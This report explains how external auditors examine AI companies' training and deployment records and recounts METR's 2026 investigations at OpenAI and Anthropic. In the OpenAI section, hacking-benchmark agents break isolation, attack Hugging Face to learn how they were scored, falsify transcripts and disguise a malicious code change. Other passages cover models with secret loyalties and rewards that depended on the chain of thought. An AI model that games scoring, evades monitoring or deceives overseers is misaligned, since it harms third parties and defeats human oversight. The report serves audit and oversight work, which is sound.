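# Forensic examination of AI training and deployment records by external technical auditors

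## What does it mean to examine an AI company's records, and what could that settle?

Forensic examination of AI records means using the traces left in an AI company's own systems to work out what the company trained and how it used the results. An external technical auditor, an outside specialist given access by the company, reads the code history, training data records, computing cluster schedules, deployed model settings and access logs. Other people should be able to check the auditor's account, and it should allow for the possibility that someone inside the company set out to deceive.

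AI companies already commission outside tests of their models, but the first on-site examinations date from 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one of them. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days.

### From training data to a served model

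A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a fairly small program that uses them to continue text. A dispute about secret training is a dispute about how those numbers got their values. The large commercial developers publish little about their training, so the clearest public picture comes from groups that release everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and training logs behind a family of models with up to 32 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI led the project.

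Engineers start by writing the training program and its settings. They keep both under version control, software that stores each version of code or text with its author and date. Each saved change is called a commit. Meanwhile, a data team gathers text, removes duplicates and junk, and mixes the sources in chosen proportions. The data lineage is the record of where the data came from, how the team changed it and which runs used it. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend recording a stable source address and a timestamp for pretraining data, the name of the model that wrote each model-generated text, and all filters and transformations.

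Pretraining comes next. The cluster works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch the program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. A job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the cluster's machines, records who ran what, where and for how long. Usage is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use, or reserved, for one hour. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, but the scheduler often records it as many separate jobs. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then did two parallel runs on a smaller, better set of data, merged the results, and did one more run to extend the length of text the model could handle. An auditor who expects one entry per model will therefore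 misread the records of even an honest company.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A checkpoint is unusually good evidence because an auditor can load it and run it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep a cryptographically signed record of each one, with its data sources, settings and test results. Ideally, they would also like a snapshot at every training step, but they concede that the storage would probably be unmanageable. Even a careful company will therefore have stretches of training with no saved weights.

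Fine-tuning is further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It usually has several stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then attempts tasks while training strengthens whatever earned a reward (reinforcement learning). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, reports that the model's developers kept and released checkpoints from every major stage, along with the training settings, data mixtures and code.

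Fine-tuning leaves the same kinds of record as pretraining, but on a much smaller scale. Based on figures from Ettinger and colleagues, the main pretraining phase works out to roughly 977,000 GPU-hours. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the team tried four settings at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Each run therefore used less than a hundredth of the GPU-hours of pretraining, and a fine-tune with a narrow aim can use far fewer.

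The last step is to configure the model and serve it. Someone picks a checkpoint, writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), sets filters, decides who may use the model and loads it onto servers. A configuration history records successive versions of these choices. Banerjee and Aarne propose adding a log of who approved the deployment, what testing took place and what behaviour the company intended, as well as a periodic check that the hash of the model on the servers matches that of a reference copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When people use the model, their requests can leave access logs, which record which person or program accessed a system, file or model and when. They can also leave transcripts, which record what the model was told, reasoned, did and answered in one session.

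Much of this describes good practice, and companies may fall well short of it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research that found documentation of AI development often incomplete and logging often inadequate, partly because hurried developers regard the paperwork as optional. A gap in the records is therefore weak evidence of concealment until the auditor knows what the company normally keeps.

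### Two suspicions

An auditor might look for undisclosed training or undisclosed use. Undisclosed training could be an entire secret training run, a hidden fine-tune of a known model, or undeclared data added to an otherwise disclosed run. Undisclosed use means that people inside the company work with a model or variant without the company having revealed that it exists or who uses it.

Companies routinely train research models and announce few of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that in May and June of that year the company began training runs for several new research models that it did not intend to release. Such internal-only models, which a company uses but does not offer to the public, are ordinary. A suspicion that a company has "undisclosed" models therefore has a definite meaning only once the company has declared, to its board, a regulator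 or the auditor, which models exist and who may use them. The auditor can then look for whatever the declaration leaves out.

Researchers worry partly about what a few insiders could do with a very capable model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in April 2025 that models with secret loyalties to an institution's leaders are a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger use "secret loyalty" to mean that a model covertly advances one party's interests while appearing to work normally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI might not need them. It also says that a company could develop sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons for its own use without the democratic checks that apply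 to a state. These arguments concern what more capable systems would make possible and are not evidence that any company has done these things.

Testing a model cannot fully replace examining records. A test gives a model questions or tasks and observes what it does, so testing a company's public products cannot reach a variant that only insiders use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give this limit as one reason for outsiders to see non-public information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that external checks at the time largely did not cover the risks of using models internally before release.

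Testing can also fail even when the auditor has access to the model. When Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained such a loyalty into small models, behavioural tests mostly missed it. A check of the training data identified the examples responsible, though less precisely as more harmless data was mixed in. But records may show that a job ran on a certain dataset without showing whether it changed the model. An auditor with access to both the records and the models can use the records to decide which two checkpoints to compare, and then test them.

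### Audit and forensic examination

Verma and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. A routine audit follows a plan. Gomez and colleagues describe a version for a company's own audit department in which the chief auditor ranks the organisation's risks, the board approves a list of reviews for the coming months, and the reviews recur. The auditor might take a sample of last quarter's model releases and check that each has the approvals the policy requires. If 38 out of 40 do, the auditor has learned something useful about how well the policy is followed, but very little about whether someone ran a secret job on a particular weekend.

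A forensic examination starts from a particular event that needs explaining. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *CFE Code of Professional Standards Interpretation and Guidance* defines a fraud examination as an engagement with a substantial purpose of preventing, detecting, investigating or resolving fraud. This includes an internal audit that an employer orders because of allegations against an employee, but not a routine audit with no known allegation. An engagement can also become a fraud examination partway through, if evidence of fraud turns up and the examiner follows it. The same could happen to an AI auditor who arrives for a yearly review and finds a training job that nobody can explain.

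A forensic auditor also has a different relationship with the company. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a financial auditor as someone who gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement and who is not the client's adversary. A forensic auditor develops facts from testimony and documents, and may well be the client's adversary. For example, in a routine audit an engineer can export last month's access log and email it to the auditor. In a forensic examination, the auditor has to ask who exported it and whether that person is under suspicion.

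The auditor still should not assume guilt. ACFE guidance gives the example of an examiner who decides at the outset that a suspect took the money and then gathers only the evidence that fits, which it treats as a likely breach of the duty of objectivity. The two kinds of work are also less distinct for AI than these definitions suggest, since the highest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would rule out material deception, though they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

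Anyone who reads records for this purpose has to keep three questions apart.

- **Are the records complete?** Completeness means that they cover everything that happened. A scheduler log may be accurate to the second and still cover only one of the company's clusters.
- **Are they genuine?** Part of this is integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the records since someone or something made them. A hash taken at the time can help to show that. It cannot show that the entry was true in the first place, because a person can describe a job wrongly on the day it runs.
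- **What do they mean?** A commit that adds an executive's name to a data filter might be the start of a secret loyalty. It might equally be a fix for a model that kept inventing a criminal record for that executive.

The absence of an incriminating entry counts against an allegation only if the records are complete. When auditors do find such an entry, it supports the allegation only if it is genuine.

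### An invented allegation

In a hypothetical case, an employee of an AI company tells an outside body that somebody secretly fine-tuned one of the company's released models in March to favour one executive. The employee also says that four people at the company use a variant of the model that is not on any list.

Either of these two claims could be true without the other. The employee has not said whether the variant favours the executive as well, or whether the model was already public in March. The release date changes what the auditor should look for. If the model was already public, someone must have replaced the copy on the servers afterwards. If it was not, the fine-tune should be among the checkpoints that led to the release.

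If the employee is right on both counts, complete and genuine records would contain roughly the following. The last column gives an innocent entry that could look much the same.

| Record | What should be there | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Commits or settings, from March or shortly before, for a fine-tuning run outside any declared project | An experiment that a team dropped |
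| Data lineage | Training examples that favour the executive, with an origin and an author | Examples that correct false statements about the executive |
| Scheduler entries | One or more March jobs that began from the model's existing weights and that no declared run explains | A restart after a crash, or one of several trial settings |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights from those jobs, with a hash that matches the released model or one of its ancestors | An ordinary update with poor paperwork |
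| Configuration history | A change that put the altered model into service, and a separate entry for the unlisted variant | An urgent repair, and a test copy that nobody deleted |
| Access logs | Requests to the variant from accounts belonging to the four people | A small team trying out the next release |
| Transcripts | Sessions between those people and the variant | Routine testing |

Each record can have an innocent explanation by itself, so the auditor learns most from whether the records connect. Suppose the data lineage records link a dataset about the executive to a training job on 14 March, the job produced a checkpoint, and that checkpoint's hash matches the hash of the model customers now use. Together, these records show that the company trained its released model on that dataset, though they leave open what the dataset was for and who knew about it. If the checkpoint exists but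 was never deployed to a server, then someone did the training but the public never received the resulting model.

The auditor also has to consider other explanations for what the employee reported. The released model might favour the executive because of a line in its system prompt, which would appear in the configuration history but not in the scheduler's records. Or the favouritism might be an unintended result of flattering press coverage in the pretraining data. In both cases the employee would be right about the favouritism but wrong about its cause. Similarly, the employee may know of four users when the access logs list two, or nineteen.

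## What have outsiders found when let in to examine such records?

METR published two examinations of this kind in 2026. The first, in August, was the investigation at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. For the second, published in November, METR spent eleven weeks working out how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. In both cases, outsiders tried to establish what had happened inside an AI company from records that the company had chosen and handed over. The examinations are therefore useful evidence on how a search for a secret training run or for misuse of a model by executives might go, although neither looked for those things.

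### The hacking incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent (a model that works on a task by itself, issuing commands to a computer) has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of characters as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

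According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored their work. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

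On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing; what instructions the agents had; what the agents did, and in what order; what their reasoning was; whether they concealed their actions; whether they worked together; and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions on a list that METR had already published for incidents like this one.

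The agreement left out some items on METR's list, including how the behaviour arose during training. To answer that, the investigators would have needed to examine training records. Instead, they worked almost entirely from transcripts and messages, which are records of use.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the package store, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both activities fell outside the agreed scope, as did the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The narrow scope helped three people produce answers within a month, but it meant they could not say whether the attack was part of a pattern.

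### How complete were the records?

The investigators originally planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts. Late on the final day they also received a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and the whole set came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

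The outside reviewers warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had compiled the transcripts and had hardly had time to look at the full board. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader collection of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that collecting the data would take substantially more time, and invited them back to ask questions about the records they already had.

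During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the outside examiners learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts with a keyword search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a reasonable way to start an internal inquiry, but it mostly finds agents that did what the company already knew about. An agent that helped in some unexpected way might not use any of the keywords.

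To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the 285 or so transcripts for the agents that had written them. A complete set of transcripts would include the action that posted each message. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the transcripts that produced only three of those 15.

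Fifteen is a small number, and OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity. The investigators therefore lacked most of the activity they were trying to explain, and they could not have learned this from the transcripts alone.

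This is a form of reconciliation, which means comparing independently produced records of the same events to find mismatches. The transcripts and the board came from different systems, so the investigators could test OpenAI's choice of transcripts without trusting the person who chose them, as long as the copy of the board was sound.

OpenAI collected a larger set for the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, using a much simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. That produced 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the investigators now had about 1,300. Outsiders can assess a rule like this more easily than a list of suspicious keywords because they can work out what it would miss,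 such as an agent that communicated only through some other channel.

METR repeated the test with 100 new messages. This time it traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, found a probable author for six more, and could not find an author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the dataset captured a bit over 90% of that activity. The second figure is lower because many transcripts stopped too early or lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset. A separate estimate suggested that these resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the lower figure.

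With a sample of 100, these percentages are approximate. A 95% confidence interval around 93 out of 100 runs from about 86% to 97%. That is good enough to describe what hundreds of agents did over several days. It would be much less reassuring in the invented case, where the employee says four people used an unlisted variant, because if those people had only a handful of sessions, every session could be in the missing tenth.

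### What the return visits repaired

The extra transcripts changed the investigators' conclusions as well as their confidence in them. With the smaller set, they often didn't know who had written a message or why, and they weren't even sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its author and see what that agent had read beforehand, which let them sort the messages by project and put the projects in order. They also corrected mistakes. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was an agent's name.

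METR also found on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only an approximate start and end for each agent. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing available. The investigators therefore looked for steps at which an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would estimate 14:10 for step 120.

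They checked the method by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and a time with close neighbours on both sides is easy to predict.

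To check their estimated times, the investigators picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. The agent had seen the time in ten of these, and the estimates were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. The sample was small, and the exact times came from the company under examination, but the investigators chose the actions, so OpenAI could not pick favorable ones. METR expects the errors to be small in most places but possibly as large as several hours near the start or end of a transcript.

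### What the investigators had to take on trust

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could request data, and OpenAI provided more on several occasions, but its staff ran every search. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the datasets were created. As a result, parts of the published account rest on OpenAI's own word (company attestation). The table gives the main examples.

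| OpenAI's statement | What the investigators could check |
|---|---|
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July | Hugging Face also reports cutting off access that day, and the transcripts agree |
| A model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June | Nothing, because this was out of scope |
| The investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | They saw one transcript from before 6 July |
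| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no evidence of redaction |
| At least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store were on the main board | This fitted their own understanding, but they did not investigate it carefully |
| OpenAI did not intend the research model for production | They did not investigate whether it might have fed into products indirectly |

Only the statement about 13 July has support from another company. The statement about the research model matters most for anyone worried about undisclosed models, because a model that is never released can still shape one that is, for example by generating its training data. The agreement put that possibility out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some context on how it had trained and used the model. The investigators could identify the model behind the attack, but they therefore could not publish a full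 account of where it came from or what else it had done.

The investigators could not use the model either. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access, so its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a large attack, but it prevented the investigators from testing explanations by putting the model in a similar situation again.

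The surviving records also had gaps. On 6 July, after agents caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of the package store. OpenAI said this erased all the messages agents had left there. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. For about the first ten days of that period, the investigators had little besides OpenAI's assurance and a single transcript.

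METR also considered whether agents had altered the copy of the message board, which OpenAI said it made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the computer cluster that ran the package store, which would have made it fairly easy to delete or edit messages. In the transcripts it had, METR found agents trying to do so but none that succeeded, and it saw little reason for them to bother. It therefore thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the copy, but it could not rule this out because it had no transcripts from those last days.

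This also affects the completeness test, because a random sample can't include deleted messages. The 93 out of 100 applies only to the messages that survived. An investigation of employees would have the same problem if the auditor's copy of a log was made after a suspect had gained administrator rights over the log.

### Who read the transcripts?

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

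The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol mainly as a classifier. In each of twelve sweeps, it went through the entire dataset looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries along with some random ones and wrote up what they found. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. However, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps the investigators did not have time to read much of it.

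Some of the analysis was wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The results could depend heavily on how the investigators worded the task. Using strict criteria, the investigators found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, compared with about 50% using looser criteria.

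In the most worrying example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to some of Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR had no specific evidence that either analysis agent intended to mislead, but said it could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol and might not have detected it.

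The findings vary in how much they depend on the model's judgement. Anyone with the data can repeat a text search that counts the agents that used the board. An account of why the agents joined the attack relies much more on which material the model selected for the investigators. The completeness test falls in between, because an analysis agent did the tracing. Overlooking an author would lower the estimate, and a false match would raise it. OpenAI repeated the earlier test and got a similar result, which is some reassurance about the method. METR says an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

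OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions explicitly noted in the text.

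METR also disclosed that its staff knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter if OpenAI had been required to let the investigators in.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

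METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned a trend rather than an incident. According to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR examined whether the capabilities of Anthropic's internal models had begun to grow faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

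METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on test scores, headcount, AI usage and the computing power spent on training. It also had employee surveys and performance data for both released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

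METR had more time than the investigators had at OpenAI and saw a wider range of data, but it still depended on what Anthropic agreed to provide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although the access went beyond what METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it examined records about the models rather than the models themselves.

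Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. The main measurement, an index combining scores from many tests, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

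The internal records made a real difference to this estimate. An outsider who follows only public launches learns of a model when it goes on sale, but METR could also use the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa considers this date among the most useful in the assessment. With it, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An auditor looking for undisclosed use would also want this date but would need more evidence, because a small group could have been using a model for weeks before most of the staff had access.

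METR also had enough information about computing power to say confidently that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It needed a reliable picture of the overall trend for this, but it did not have to account for every job on the cluster. METR's estimate would hardly have changed if Anthropic had left out a job as small as the invented March fine-tune.

The interviews were harder to interpret. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that they worked about 12 times faster with the best model available inside Anthropic, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Employees disagreed about what was driving the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain.

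### The public and private risk reports

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, in which it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

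The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about whether it was above or below two. Chan and Huamani report that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference also mattered somewhat for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

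This is the closest either exercise came to the kind of discovery an external technical auditor might hope to make, because it involved a gap between what a company told the public and what it wrote internally. METR needed no special forensic technique, since it had both versions and could compare them. But it had both only because Anthropic gave it a document that made the public one look incomplete. Someone running a secret training job would be unlikely to mention it in a risk report, even a private one.

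### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic, like OpenAI, could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

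Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy for managing risks from more capable models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. METR described Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team did not fully agree on what to conclude.

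OpenAI had much the same right in August and used it far less. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A company can publish a fairly detailed account of how its agents attacked somebody else without revealing much about how to build a better model, but figures on its research progress could reveal more to competitors.

An inquiry into a secret training run would be more like the Anthropic assessment in this respect. The key evidence would be how much computing the run used, what data went into it and when it took place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly. Under similar terms, an auditor who found an unexplained training job might be allowed to report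 it but not its size, date or dataset. Readers then could not judge for themselves whether the job was a hidden fine-tune or an experiment that someone forgot to document.

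## What do code history and training data records reveal about undisclosed training?

The investigators at OpenAI worked from records of a model's use. Code history and training data records cover the model's earlier training. If a company keeps these records well, an auditor can start from the model that customers use and list the training runs and datasets that shaped it. The records are less helpful with a model that never contributed to a release.

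### Commits and run configurations

In Git, the version control software that most programmers use, a commit contains a snapshot of every file in the project. It also contains the names of the people who wrote and saved the change, two dates, a short message and the identifier of the commit before it. Git computes a hash of all this, which becomes the commit's identifier. If someone changes one character of a file in an old commit, that commit and every commit built on it get new identifiers. The dates are less reliable because they come from the programmer's computer, so an auditor has to check them against other records.

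A commit shows that some code existed, not that anyone ran it. Datasets and weights are also usually too large for Git, so companies store them elsewhere and the code only points to them. To learn what happened in a particular run, the auditor needs the run configuration, which is the list of settings the run started with. A complete one includes:

- the version of the code, as a commit identifier
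- the checkpoint that training started from, unless the weights started as random numbers
- the datasets, with their versions and proportions
- the reward rules, if the run used reinforcement learning (the tasks, and the program or model that scored each attempt)
- numerical settings, such as how far each batch may move the weights, and the place where the run saved its checkpoints

In the invented case, the configuration for a run on 14 March might list a mixture of 95% routine conversations and 5% examples about the executive. The code history might then show that an engineer added the second dataset on 12 March with the message "update data mix". Many commit messages for legitimate changes are just as vague. The auditor would also want to see any discussion from a colleague's review of the change.

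### Tracing a model's ancestry

Data lineage can be drawn as a graph. Each dataset or checkpoint is a point, and each run or data-processing job adds arrows from its inputs to its output. The arrows never form a loop, because nobody can make a checkpoint from its own descendants. A model's ancestors are all the points with a path of arrows leading to it.

The auditor works backwards. They hash the weights on the servers, find the record with the same hash, list its inputs, and do the same for each input in turn. They stop at material from outside the company or at weights that started as random numbers. For the invented March fine-tune, the search might produce this:

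| Item | How someone made it | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the servers | Conversion for serving, 18 March | Checkpoint D |
| Checkpoint D | Fine-tuning run, 14 March | Checkpoint C, routine conversations, executive dataset |
| Checkpoint C | Reinforcement learning, February | Checkpoint B, practice tasks, reward rules |
| Checkpoint B | Fine-tuning on example answers, January | Checkpoint A, example conversations |
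| Checkpoint A | Pretraining, the previous autumn | Pretraining data, random starting weights |
| Executive dataset | Data script, 12 March | 400 news articles, 5,000 answers from an internal model |
| Internal model | No record | No record |

The chain of checkpoints goes back to pretraining, as it should. If the company declared every run in the table except the one on 14 March, the auditor has found an undisclosed fine-tune among the released model's ancestors. But the auditor would not have found the last row by following only the checkpoints. The answers in the executive dataset came from an internal model with no record of its own. That model could be the unlisted variant the employee described or an old test model that somebody deleted.

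Engineers often convert weights to a more compact number format before serving them, so the hash of the model on the servers may not match any checkpoint. The auditor then needs a record of the conversion, or has to repeat it and compare the result. A checkpoint in the graph can also have more than one parent, as happened when the Olmo team merged two runs.

Tracing backwards from the release finds only what contributed to it. If the four employees use a variant that someone made from Checkpoint C and that contributed nothing to the release, it would not appear in the table. The auditor therefore also has to search forwards, from each important checkpoint and each sensitive dataset to everything made from it. Even this finds only runs with a record of their inputs. To look for the rest, the auditor has to check whether all of the cluster's computing time is accounted for.

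### Where the trail breaks

Sometimes a checkpoint has no recorded parent, often for the innocent reason that an engineer copied a file to a new folder and started work from the copy. In that case, the copy has the same hash as the original, so the auditor can reconnect the two. If no hash matches, the auditor can compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so the closest known checkpoint is a good candidate for the parent. This comparison can suggest which model someone started from, but it can't show when the training happened or what data it used.

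If a dataset has no recorded source, its origin is harder to trace. The auditor can read the dataset, search it for text that also appears in other datasets, and ask the people who used it. These steps don't reliably establish who assembled it or why, and if a model wrote the text, there may be no original to find.

The most misleading gap in these records occurs when someone launches a run from uncommitted code. An engineer changes a file and starts the run without committing the change, so the configuration lists the previous commit. The record looks complete, but an auditor who opens that commit will read a slightly different program from the one that ran. Some experiment-tracking software stores a copy of any uncommitted changes with the run. Without that copy, the auditor could repeat a short stretch of training with the committed code and check how closely the result matches the next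 saved checkpoint. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so a small difference would prove little.

These breaks matter more when they are rare at the company. A run that used uncommitted code means very little if 40 of the 200 fine-tuning runs in March did the same, but if the run on 14 March was the only one, someone at the company should explain it.

### Mistakes that two companies found in their own training

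In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally trained models with rewards that depended on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Developers usually try to prevent this by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward.

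Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know how much this had changed the final model's reasoning.

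Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other such lapses. One was a separate technical error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The other, an earlier case with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities inside the company about whether to hide the reasoning.

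Redwood argued that someone who looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error, if they knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If a fraction *p* of episodes has a fault, the chance that *n* random episodes include at least one faulty one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 8%, the chance that 100 examples include no faulty episode is about 1 in 4,000. When *p* is 0.01%, 100 examples would include a faulty episode only about 1% of the time, and the reviewer would need roughly 30,000 examples for a 95% chance.

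Redwood suggested changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes, a test that does not require anyone to read the examples. Redwood guessed that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, though it was speculating from outside about how Anthropic organises the work.

An external technical auditor could run both checks. With a good code history, they could also look for the commit that introduced the fault once they had found it, and list every run that used that version of the code or a later one. Such a list would expose the kind of error that goes unnoticed through three models.

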